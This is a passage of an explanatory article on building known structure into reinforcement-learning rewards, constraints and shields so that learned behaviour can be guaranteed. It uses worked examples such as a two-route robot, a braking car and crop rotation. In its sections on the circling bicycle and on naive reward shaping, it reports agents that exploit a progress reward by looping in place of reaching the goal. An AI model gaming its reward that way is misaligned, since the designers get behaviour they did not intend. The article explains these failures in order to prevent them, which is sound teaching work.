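# Building known structure into rewards and constraints to guarantee reinforcement learning behaviour

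## What a guarantee on learned behaviour means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, steer robots and manage energy storage. The designer writes the reward, but the behaviour comes from training, so the designer cannot tell from the code what the trained agent will do.

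A designer often knows useful things before training starts, such as that a certain state is a crash, how much room a vehicle needs to stop, or that the key has to come before the door. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* (2026) describes the common practice as adding bonuses for progress and penalties for undesirable states to the reward. The designer can also put the knowledge into a limit on some cost, or into a rule about which actions the agent may take. Done well, any of these can yield a guarantee, which here means a statement about the agent's behaviour that has been proved from stated assumptions and is therefore stronger evidence than a good record in tests.

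### Markov decision processes

Most of this work describes the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* define it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. At each step the agent is in one state and picks one action. The transition probabilities then fix how likely each next state is, and they depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. (That condition is what "Markov" refers to.)

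Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action.

To compare policies one needs a score for a whole run, and the usual score is the return: the sum of the rewards along the run, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, writes the value of a policy at a state as

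E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

where R₁ is the reward on the first step from that state, R₂ the reward on the next one, and E stands for the average over everything chance may do. So the first reward counts in full, and each further step of delay costs another factor of γ. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. There may be several, if they tie.

### A robot with two routes

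Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The short route to its goal takes two moves, and the robot falls on the second with probability 0.1. The safe route takes four moves, and the robot never falls. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The run ends when the robot falls or reaches the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9.

On the short route, the reward comes with the second move, so it is discounted to 0.9, and the agent receives it only nine times in ten. The value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On the safe route, the reward is certain but comes with the fourth move, so it is discounted three times and the value is 0.9³ = 0.729. The optimal policy therefore takes the short route and falls in one run out of ten.

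The short route is the right choice under this reward. When only reaching the goal earns a reward, discounting favours shorter paths, as Jamieson points out for a navigation problem in lecture slides on reinforcement learning. Here the detour's two extra moves reduce the value of arriving by 19 per cent, while the risk of falling reduces it by only 10 per cent. The short route would stay ahead for any risk of falling below 0.19. If the designer wanted the robot to reach the goal and not fall, the reward leaves out the second requirement, since a fall carries no penalty beyond the loss of the 1 the robot would have earned. To get the safe route, the designer has to penalise falls, set a limit on them, or remove the short route.

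### Why the result does not depend on the learner

The calculation above did not depend on how the robot learns, which is why reward design can support a guarantee at all. The underlying result, which the lecture notes *MDP Basics* call the fundamental theorem of MDPs, is that the optimal values are the only solution of an equation, and that any greedy policy, meaning one that always takes an action that looks best by those values, is optimal.

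The equation (the Bellman optimality equation) is a piece of bookkeeping. Write V(s) for the best value attainable from state s. Then

V(s) = max over actions a of E[R + γV(s′)],

where R is the reward for the step and s′ is the state that follows. In words: the best you can do from here is the best available combination of the next reward and the discounted best you can do from there. For the robot it can be solved backwards. One move before the goal on the safe route, V is 1. A move earlier it is 0.9, then 0.81, and choosing the safe route at the fork is therefore worth 0.729. One move before the goal on the short route V is 0.9, because of the risk, and choosing that route at the fork is worth 0.81. The greedy choice is the larger number.

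The equation has only one solution because applying its right-hand side brings any two different guesses at the values closer together. If two guesses differ by at most d at any state, the results differ by at most 0.9d, since the guesses enter only after multiplication by γ. Forty-four rounds shrink any difference more than a hundredfold. Applying the right-hand side leaves a solution unchanged, so two distinct solutions would have to stay the same distance apart while also moving closer together, which is impossible.

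The states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor together determine the set of optimal policies before any learning begins. If a designer can prove that every policy in that set has some property, the proof holds whichever algorithm is used to search for an optimal policy.

This is a strong result, but "whichever algorithm" covers only algorithms that maximise this particular quantity. Some popular ones maximise the return plus a bonus for randomness in the policy (entropy regularisation), which is a different problem with different optimal policies. For that case, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that a large enough penalty on failure makes the optimal policy safe up to a tolerance. The designer can make this tolerance as small as desired, but the theorem does not guarantee full safety. The decision problem also has to stay fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework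 for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that the established guarantees for auxiliary rewards concern fixed signals, whereas in many current systems the signal changes during training.

The learner also has to reach an optimal policy, and the theorem does not guarantee that a given algorithm, with a given neural network and a finite amount of data, will reach one or even come close.

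### The bicycle that rode in circles

The theorem also applies when the reward ranks bad behaviour first. A better algorithm will not help then, and may make matters worse by finding the bad behaviour more reliably. A simulated bicycle from the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen showed this clearly. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to learn to balance and then to ride to a goal. Balancing is already hard, and an agent that earns nothing until it happens to reach a distant goal may wait a very long time for its first useful signal. So in their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal.

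The reward function did not penalise the agent for driving away from the goal. According to the passage Klassen quotes from the original paper, the agent then drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, and this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". On every lap, the bicycle collected reward while approaching the goal and lost none while moving away. (Some retellings, such as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), have the bicycle circle the goal instead.) It probably helped that a bicycle holds a circle of the right size very steadily.

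Klassen simplifies the problem to a few states in a row, without discounting. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every move in the right direction earns an extra 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. It can repeat this forever, and its total reward will eventually exceed any finite reward for reaching the goal. Going back and forth is therefore the optimal policy in this small version, and an agent that failed to find it would be the worse learner.

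The designers of the bicycle agent were right that getting closer to a goal is generally how one reaches it, but they turned that knowledge into a reward the agent could collect repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* quotes textbook advice to keep prior knowledge about how to do the task out of the reward altogether. That seems too strict. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced bugs of this sort to auxiliary rewards of the wrong form. A progress reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it subtracts as much for moving away from the goal as it adds for moving closer.

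### Which policies a guarantee covers

When a learning method is called "guaranteed safe", the proof may cover the optimal policy alone, every policy the agent can execute, or one particular policy produced by training. These guarantees are very different, especially in what they imply about the agent's behaviour while it is still learning.

Reward design gives a guarantee about the optimal policy. For example, *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that for deterministic systems, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty on failure makes every optimal controller avoid failure wherever it is still avoidable, and larger penalties work too. The designer can use this result without knowing the dynamics exactly. But the proof does not cover training, and Massiani and colleagues say that learning safely is not their subject. They also leave open whether the result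 holds when a neural network represents the controller. The proof needs the values of safe and unsafe states to be independent, but changing such a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others.

An agent can fail many times in training even when the best policy under its reward is the desired behaviour. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), reports on an earlier agent from the bicycle project that learned only to balance. It was punished whenever the bicycle fell over, so the best policy was to stay upright. The agent learned to do this for 1,000 seconds, after falling about 500 times on average. The bicycle was simulated, so the falls did no harm.

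Even an agent that has learned the right policy will keep failing as long as it explores. For example, the designer of the two-route robot might repair the reward so that the safe route is best. If the robot learns this but still chooses between the routes at random in one run in ten, it will take the short route in one run in 20 and fall in one run in 200.

Methods that limit expected cost mostly belong here too, although people often present them as the safer alternative to rewards. The limit applies to the average over runs, so a single run can exceed it. *ProSh* (2025) says that traditional techniques for such problems converge towards a safe policy but give no formal guarantee, either during training or for the final policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) warns that constraints which hold only on average or in the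 long run allow occasional dangerous violations.

A guarantee on every executable policy applies during training. The designer restricts the actions, typically with a component that blocks unsafe ones (a shield), and the proof covers every policy that uses only the remaining actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives the general argument. An action passes the check only if every state it might lead to is safe and has at least one action that also passes. If the agent starts in a state with such an action, then by induction it will always have one. The argument holds for any learner, even one that is untrained, badly tuned or choosing at random.

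When the robot is required never to fall, the check rejects the second move of the short route. If the robot cannot turn back after the first move, the check has to reject that move too, because it leads to a state with no acceptable action. Only the safe route remains, so the robot takes it even on its first day of training.

A guarantee requires knowledge of the system. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers everything safety-relevant that the real system might do, and their approach does not apply without one. The check may also reject safe actions, because it accepts only what it can verify. This matters for performance because a hard constraint can forbid actions that an optimal policy needs, as *The Mechanism Matters* (2026) notes. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss for models that give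 a set of possible transition probabilities instead of exact ones. They prove that their shield admits only safe policies, and that it admits every policy that is safe under the whole set. Other methods learn part of the safety check from data, so their guarantee is only as good as what they learned. For example, *ProSh*'s guarantee during training depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of future cost.

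The remaining possibility is a guarantee on one trained policy. The designer trains the agent by any method, stops training, and then tries to prove that the resulting policy meets the requirement. In the robot example, the designer follows the policy from the fork and calculates the chance of a fall, which is 0 on the safe route and 0.1 on the short one. The proof does not depend on whether the policy is optimal or how it was trained, so it can cover neural-network controllers, for which it is still an open question whether the result of Massiani and colleagues holds.

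A proof about a learned policy cannot cover training, which is over before the checking starts. Krasowski and colleagues therefore exclude methods that only verify learned policies from their survey, which covers safety both during and after learning. Whether the lack of a guarantee during training matters depends on where the robot learns. Five hundred falls would use some computing time in a simulator but would probably end the project on a real machine. The proof also applies only to the policy that the designer checked, so if the robot keeps learning after deployment, the designer has to check it again.

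## Stating what is known and what must hold

Work on a guarantee starts by listing the facts about the system separately from the conditions its behaviour must meet. For example, it is a fact that a car needs 25 metres to stop, and a condition that it must not hit the wall. The bicycle agent's designers rewarded a fact as if it were the condition.

### A car too fast to stop

Most designers can at least list the failure states, such as a robot on the floor, an overflowed tank or a car touching the wall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that the designer can supply this list. It does not require the designer to identify the states from which failure is unavoidable, because that takes knowledge of the system's dynamics.

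Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If it is still at full speed 20 metres from the wall, it will crash whatever the driver does. At that point the car has not yet broken a rule that only forbids touching the wall, so the rule applies too late to prevent the crash.

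The rule has to keep the car out of such positions. For this, Massiani and colleagues use the viability kernel, a control theory term for the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure for ever. In the example, a car at speed v is in the kernel if it has more than v²/16 metres left, so doubling the speed quadruples the room it needs. A car in the kernel can always stay there, but one that leaves will crash within a finite time, so the kernel is the largest set of states that a controller can keep safe.

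The designer may also know the longest time a doomed car can go before it crashes. Full braking delays the crash longest, but a doomed car hits the wall before full braking can stop it. Stopping from a top speed of 30 metres per second takes 3.75 seconds, so every doomed car crashes within that time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* assumes a bound of this kind. A planner that predicts perfectly that far ahead can then avoid the doomed states without a list of them. The penalty result of Massiani and colleagues also needs such a bound, and the penalty must be larger if failure can take longer.

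In a system with finitely many states and no randomness, there is always a bound on how long a doomed run can last before it fails. Such a run cannot return to an earlier state, because it could then repeat the loop for ever and never fail. Smooth physical models often have no such bound. For example, suppose a broom is balanced on a hand that can push only so hard, and it tilts too far for the hand to correct. The closer the tilt is to the largest one the hand can correct, the longer the broom takes to fall, and in the model this time has no upper limit. Massiani and colleagues remark that such predictions often disagree with observations, even when the model is otherwise accurate.

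Their definition of the kernel is for systems without randomness. In systems with randomness, the designer has to decide whether "can avoid failure" means with certainty or with some probability. For example, if the two-route robot cannot turn back after the first move of the short route, it then faces a 0.1 risk of falling. That state is unacceptable to a designer who wants certainty, but acceptable to one who tolerates a fall in every ten runs on average.

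### Orders, shapes and bounds

Some knowledge is about how to succeed. The designer of a delivery robot usually knows roughly how far each place is from the destination, even if the map leaves out a few obstacles, and may also know that the steps must be done in a certain order. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses a small simulated office in which the agent must complete sub-tasks in a fixed order and receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 as it does so. What the agent should do next depends on what it has already done as well as where it is.

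Designers sometimes know from theory what a good policy looks like. For example, a machine part may wear out through ten levels, with a choice at each level between keeping and replacing it. If running costs and the risk of further wear both rise with wear, some optimal policy keeps the part below a threshold level and replaces it at or above that level. There are 1,024 ways to choose between the two actions at ten levels, but only 11 of them have this form. Other problems have monotone policies, in which the action moves in only one direction as the state increases, such as ordering more stock the emptier the warehouse is.

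Designers rarely know exact transition probabilities, but they often know bounds on them, and a bound may be enough to determine the optimal policy. A designer who knows only that the two-route robot's risk of falling is between 0.05 and 0.15 can tell which route is optimal, because the whole range is below the break-even point of 0.19.

It helps to write such knowledge in a form that a program can check. Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023), in *System III*, wrote theirs as logical formulas: the speed lies between two limits, the car is within its lane, the distance to every hazard exceeds a bound. A neural network predicted the next state, and the agent received an extra reward of 1 if the prediction satisfied the formula. On simulated robot tasks, the agent satisfied the constraints 95 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for two standard methods for constrained problems, and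 16 and 42 per cent for two methods without constraints. These are good test results, but the method does not guarantee that the constraints hold, because the agent still violated them 5 per cent of the time and the reward depends on a learned prediction.

Formulas can also be wrong. At one point the paper prints the inequality for the hazards backwards, which would require the robot to stay close to every unsafe cell. An agent trained on that version would have learned to stay close to them.

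### Turning a requirement into a specification

Proving that a robot is safe requires first defining "safe". Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found seven common ways of writing the safety condition, and a policy that meets one can badly fail another.

The strictest requirement is that, with probability 1, the system never enters a given set of states. A popular and much weaker requirement is that the expected total of some cost stays below a limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, which must not use more energy before its next charge than the battery holds. If the limit applies only to the average, it allows a policy under which half the trips need 60 per cent of the battery and the other half need 130 per cent, since the average is 95 per cent. The car would then run out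 of charge on half its trips. The driver wants a limit that holds on every trip, or at least on nearly every trip.

"Nearly every" leads to a requirement on probability: the chance of ever entering the unsafe set must stay below a threshold. Wachi and colleagues call this hard to solve directly, and most earlier work on it relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One approach replaces the requirement with an easier one by means of an inequality:

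P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

The probability that a run has any unsafe steps is at most the expected number of unsafe steps per run, because each unsafe run adds 1 to the count of unsafe runs and at least 1 to the count of unsafe steps. Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.05 therefore ensures that, on average, at most one run in 20 is ever unsafe.

The replacement is stricter than the original requirement. A policy that fails in one run out of 100, and spends 50 steps in the unsafe set when it does, has an expected 0.5 unsafe steps per run. It meets a 5 per cent limit on failures but exceeds the substitute limit of 0.05 by a factor of ten. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply the requirement on probability, though the two are not equivalent. Discounting weakens that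 implication. With a discount factor of 0.9, an unsafe step 44 steps into the run counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start, so a policy can meet a discounted limit despite late failures.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) first defines a system reaching a goal region by its long-run behaviour, and notes that this definition does not guarantee arrival at any finite time. To control how fast the system approaches the goal, it uses a function β(d, t) that limits how far away the system can be after time t if it started at distance d. The same function must work for every starting state. For example, if β(d, t) = d/2ᵗ, a system that starts 8 metres from the goal is within 10 centimetres of it after seven steps.

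For requirements about sequences there is linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that combines statements about single steps with "and", "or" and "not", and with words for time such as "always", "eventually" and "until". "Do not open the door until you hold the key" is a formula in this language. (It also obliges the agent to get the key at some point, which a designer may or may not intend.)

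Designers have to combine several requirements into one specification before they compute a policy. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a hypothetical rat that wants a big piece of cheese and a small one. The small piece is off to one side in one situation and off to the other side in another. If the rat wants all three pieces and averages its best paths for the two situations, it walks straight to the big piece and misses both small ones.

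### "Never" and "eventually"

In computer science, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing later can repair it. No finite stretch of behaviour can break a liveness property. A robot that stands at the fork for an hour has kept "never fall", and it has not broken "eventually reach the goal" either, because it may still set off.

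Testing alone can therefore reveal that an agent violates a safety property, but not that it violates a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, a robot violates "reach the goal within four moves" if it has not arrived after four moves.

Designers usually need both safety and liveness properties. "Never open the door before holding the key" is a safety property, which an agent can satisfy by doing nothing. "Eventually open the door" is a liveness property, which an agent can satisfy by kicking the door in. To satisfy both, the agent has to fetch the key and then open the door. A shield can enforce the safety property by blocking actions, but this does not make an idle agent move, so the liveness property usually has to come from the reward.

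### A crop rotation that no reward expresses

Before choosing reward values, it helps to check whether any reward could express the task. The reward hypothesis, an old conjecture, holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of some reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined it for rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a possibly incomplete ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs of a fixed length, and proved that each form includes tasks that no such reward can express.

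The proof needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a farmer plants either wheat or beans in a field every spring and autumn. To protect the soil, she wants different crops in the two seasons, but does not mind which crop goes in which season. The states are the seasons, which alternate whatever she plants. Of the four deterministic policies, WB (wheat in spring, beans in autumn) and BW are acceptable, and WW and BB are not.

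Let r(season, crop) be any reward. Since the seasons do not depend on the planting, every policy visits spring equally often, and likewise autumn. Call the discounted numbers of visits S and A. (If γ is 0.9 and the farmer starts in spring, S is about 5.26 and A about 4.74.) Then

V(WB) = S·r(spring, wheat) + A·r(autumn, beans),

V(BW) = S·r(spring, beans) + A·r(autumn, wheat).

Together these contain each of the four rewards once, with the weight of its season. The values of WW and BB, added together, contain exactly the same four terms. So for every reward,

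V(WB) + V(BW) = V(WW) + V(BB).

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. If WB and BW are both optimal, WW and BB must be too. According to Abel and colleagues, changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor would not help. An action that is optimal in one state stays optimal whichever optimal action the agent takes in the other, so the reward cannot make the right crop for autumn depend on the choice in spring. The same problem arises when a robot on a grid may move in any direction but must always move in the same one.

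This matters less for a guarantee than it may seem, because the farmer only needs every optimal policy to be acceptable, not every acceptable policy to be optimal. She can easily ensure this with a reward of 1 for wheat in spring and 1 for beans in autumn, which gives WB a value of 10, WW 5.26, BB 4.74 and BW 0. But she has then chosen the spring crop herself, although beans in spring might have yielded more, and finding that out may have been the reason for using a learning algorithm.

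Abel and colleagues also give a method that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each weighted by the discounted number of times the policy collects it. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality, and a linear program can solve for the rewards. For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any worse policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and it must become one of these policies before it enters the acceptable set. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, as long as the rewards may be any real numbers.

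The researchers ran the method on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, a reward existed for some sets and not for others, and rewards existed less often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The researchers also tried a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways with probability 0.35. Under both acceptable policies, an agent next to the fire never chose a direction that could take it into the fire, and relied on slips to make progress. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire made slightly different policies optimal, while the computed reward led the agent quickly to an acceptable policy.

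The method requires the designer to know the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face may be unable to express the task.

### Remembering the last crop

The farmer can solve this problem by including the last crop in the state as well as the season. She can then give a reward of 1 whenever the new crop differs from the last one. Only alternating earns this reward every time, so WB and BW are both optimal (the first planting can earn 1 either way) and the unacceptable policies are not. If the reward for alternating outweighs any difference in yield, she can add the value of the harvest, and the learning algorithm will find which rotation pays better.

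The same fix works for tasks whose steps must follow a set order. A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks progress through the task and sets the reward accordingly. *FORM* (2025) describes its state as an external memory. In the office example with three sub-tasks, the automaton needs four states, one for each number of completed sub-tasks from zero to three. The agent chooses its action based on both its location and the automaton's state, so there are four times as many states as with location alone.

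An agent may need memory even when its task does not specify an order of events. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) describes an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. Its goal is a high average total, with a heavy penalty for variance. The best plan is to choose the opposite of the first number so that the total is always 1, and the agent must remember the first number to do this.

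### Which preferences a reward can carry

Abel and colleagues showed that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward. Bowling and colleagues, including Abel, then asked exactly which tasks can be. They started from preferences between histories (everything the agent observes and does) and between gambles on histories, rather than between policies. They proved that a reward on single steps, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, represents such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

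Four of the axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. The preferences must cover every pair of options and contain no cycles. Mixing each of two options with the same third option must not change which is better (independence). If one option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as it (continuity). The fifth axiom concerns time. Adding the same step to the start of two histories may shrink the preference between them but must not reverse it. The factor by which the preference shrinks becomes the discount factor for that step.

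The crop rotation violates the fifth axiom because the spring crop reverses the farmer's preference for autumn. She prefers beans after wheat and wheat after beans. Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples fails for a different reason, which is that the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that neither ever reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so the framework of Bowling and colleagues gives no basis for preferring one. That seems right, as few designers would care about the difference. Bowling and colleagues' result explains the crop example but does not resolve it, since a farmer whose state holds only the season still has no reward that allows both rotations.

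Limits on expected cost can violate independence and continuity, and for some constrained problems no reward with a weighted cost gives the right answer. But limits can also express things a single reward cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, showed this for the two-state example. In the farmer's terms, one reward gives 1 for each planting of beans and must have an expected total of at least 2. A second gives −1 for each planting of beans and must have an expected total of at least −8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted number of bean plantings is 0 for all-wheat, 10 for all-beans, and 5.26 and 4.74 for the two rotations, so only the rotations, which are the acceptable policies, meet both limits.

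Miura proved that enough such limits can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the rest, provided that no acceptable policy visits each state and action exactly as often as an unacceptable one. The restriction to deterministic policies matters, because a farmer who tosses a coin every season has an expected bean count of 5 and also passes, even though she repeats the last crop half the time. Better limits would not exclude her either, since her average visits are halfway between those of the two rotations, and any limits that allow both rotations allow everything between them. Adding memory to the state solves this case too, because she then misses half the rewards for alternating.

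No single formalism for specifying objectives is best for every requirement. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 formalisms in pairs by the rankings of all policies each can express. They considered full rankings, not just the optimal policies, because training often stops short of the optimum. They found no formalism that is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods.

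To see the gaps, suppose an agent must never pull a certain lever, and one policy pulls it with probability 0.001 at each step. In an endless run, this policy will eventually pull the lever, so it satisfies the LTL formula with probability 0, while a policy that never pulls it satisfies the formula with probability 1. With a penalty of 1 for each pull and a discount factor of 0.9, the expected returns of the two policies differ by only 0.01, and the difference shrinks to zero as the probability of a pull does. This is one sign that no discounted reward reproduces every temporal formula. LTL has a different limit. A run either satisfies a formula or does not, so in an environment without randomness LTL cannot rank three deterministic policies first, second and third. The long-run average reward ignores anything that happens only near the start.

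None of these can express indifference above a threshold. If a designer wants a success rate of at least 50 per cent and does not care how far it exceeds that, any score averaged over runs misrepresents her preference, because a score that favours success keeps rising with the success rate. Subramani and colleagues get the right ranking by applying a cut-off to the average itself. This is a reason to write such a requirement as a constraint and use the reward for what the designer wants more of.

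### Choosing a mechanism

Often more than one mechanism fits the same knowledge. For example, a list of unsafe states can go into a shield or into the reward. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies switching between an untrusted controller and a safe one. It changes the rewards on unsafe states so that ordinary reinforcement learning finds an optimal safe policy. The choice of mechanism depends on whether failures during training matter and how good the designer's model is.

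The table lists a first choice for each case. Potential-based shaping adds a reward when the agent moves closer to the goal and subtracts the same amount if it moves back. A constrained MDP is an MDP with limits on expected costs. A certificate is a proof about a finished policy, or a function that serves as such a proof.

| What the designer knows | What must hold | Mechanism | What the guarantee covers |
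|---|---|---|---|
| Failure states, and a bound on how soon failure follows | Never enter the failure set | Penalty on failure | Optimal policies of a system without randomness, wherever failure is avoidable; not training |
| Everything the system might do | Never enter the failure set | Shield | Every policy the agent can execute, including during training |
| Bounds on transition probabilities | Keep the failure probability below a threshold | Shield computed for the whole range | Every policy the agent can execute, if the true probabilities lie within the bounds |
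| Rough distance to the goal | Learn faster without changing the task | Potential-based shaping | The optimal policies stay the same; no new property |
| Required order of steps | Satisfy a temporal formula | Reward machine | Optimal policies that use the machine's memory, if the reward matches the formula |
| A cost and its limit | Keep the expected cost below the limit | Constrained MDP | The average over runs of a policy that solves the problem; single runs may exceed the limit |
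| Threshold or monotone shape of a good policy | Keep to that shape | Search only among policies of that shape | The shape of every policy the agent can execute; optimality only for the best of them, where theory supports the shape |
| A goal region and a model of the system | Settle within a given time | Certificate for the trained policy | That one policy, until it changes |

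## Adding hints to the reward without changing the best policy

The two-route robot earns its only reward at the goal. A designer who knows roughly where the goal lies can try to speed up learning by adding smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. The circling bicycle shows how this can go wrong. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards leave the best policies unchanged.

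### Two ways to pay for progress

Suppose the robot can turn back on the safe route, and the designer adds 0.5 for every forward move and nothing for a move back. Going one cell forward and back again then earns 0.5 every two moves. Doing this for ever is worth

0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63.

Walking the whole safe route earns four bonuses and the goal reward, which comes to 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.729 = 2.45. The best policy under this reward is to walk to the last cell before the goal and then move back and forth forever between that cell and the one behind it, which is worth 3.08. One move from the goal, finishing is worth 1.5, while turning back is worth 2.37.

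The alternative is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for a move from s to s′. With a potential of 0 at the start and 0.5 at the next cell, the forward move earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The move back earns 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and because it comes one step later it counts as −0.45. The loop earns exactly 0, however often the robot repeats it.

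The factor γ is easy to forget. If a designer adds 0.5 for a forward move and subtracts 0.5 for a move back, the robot gains 0.05 per lap, so looping forever is worth 0.26.

### Why the ranking of policies stays the same

For a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels its partner in the third, and so on. (Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.) After T steps only two terms remain:

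γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term goes to 0. If the run ends, the designer removes the term by giving the end state a potential of 0. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no action can change it. Every policy's value at a state therefore drops by the potential of that state, so the best policy stays the best. For the same reason, as Klassen notes, near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

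We can check this on the safe route with potentials of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 along the way and 0 at the goal. The four moves earn 0.45, 0.4, 0.35 and −0.5, where the last is the goal reward of 1 minus the potential of 1.5. Their discounted sum is 0.729, the same as without shaping.

The cancellation happens within each run, so the designer does not need to know the transition probabilities, and it does not matter how much of the environment the agent can see. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this to extend the result to agents that see only a few cells around them. The result also holds for algorithms that add a bonus for randomness to the return, since shaping does not change how random a given policy is. But shaping cannot repair a bad task reward. With any potential, the optimal policy for the two-route robot still takes the short route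 and falls in one run out of ten.

The theorem also shows that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that preserves the best policy whatever the transition probabilities and task reward are. If an extra reward F(s, a, s′) is not the discounted difference of some potential, then there are transition probabilities and a task reward, on the same states and actions, for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it.

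Some bonuses that don't come from a potential are also harmless. In a corridor where the robot can only walk forward, a bonus of 0.5 per move changes nothing, because the robot has no choices to make. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one given task, and these go well beyond potentials. For example, the short route beats the safe one by 0.081, so a bonus of 0.08 for choosing the safe route would leave the short one ahead. But the designer has to know the gap to be sure that 0.08 is small enough, and a designer who knows the gap has little left for the robot to learn.

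### Building the potential

The ideal potential is the optimal value function. For the two-route robot, this is 0.81 at the fork, 0.9 in the middle of the short route, and 0.81, 0.9 and 1 along the safe one. With these potentials, every move on the short route earns 0 on average. The first move onto the safe route earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081, which equals the return lost by taking the detour. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because the immediate reward already accounts for the long-term consequences.

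Nobody knows the optimal values before training, but a rough estimate is often available. Klassen describes one of the 1999 experiments, in which an agent crossed a grid from corner to corner and received a reward of −1 per step. An attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Since each step towards the goal makes about 0.8 units of progress, the researchers set each cell's potential to −(moves to the goal)/0.8, so a cell eight moves away had a potential of −10. They also tried half that potential.

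If a task has subgoals, the potential can depend on how many the agent has completed. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. The potential was −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is a rough estimate of the steps required. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is halfway to the next subgoal. With t = 40, the potential rises from −36 at the start to −4 once the agent has all four flags. The state has to include n because the potential must be a function of the state.

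Requirements may also differ in importance. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, start from a ranked list in which safety comes first, then the target, then comfort. Their method translates the list into rewards, with the target reward depending on the safety reward and the comfort reward depending on both. A simple potential with this structure is

S + S·T + S·T·C,

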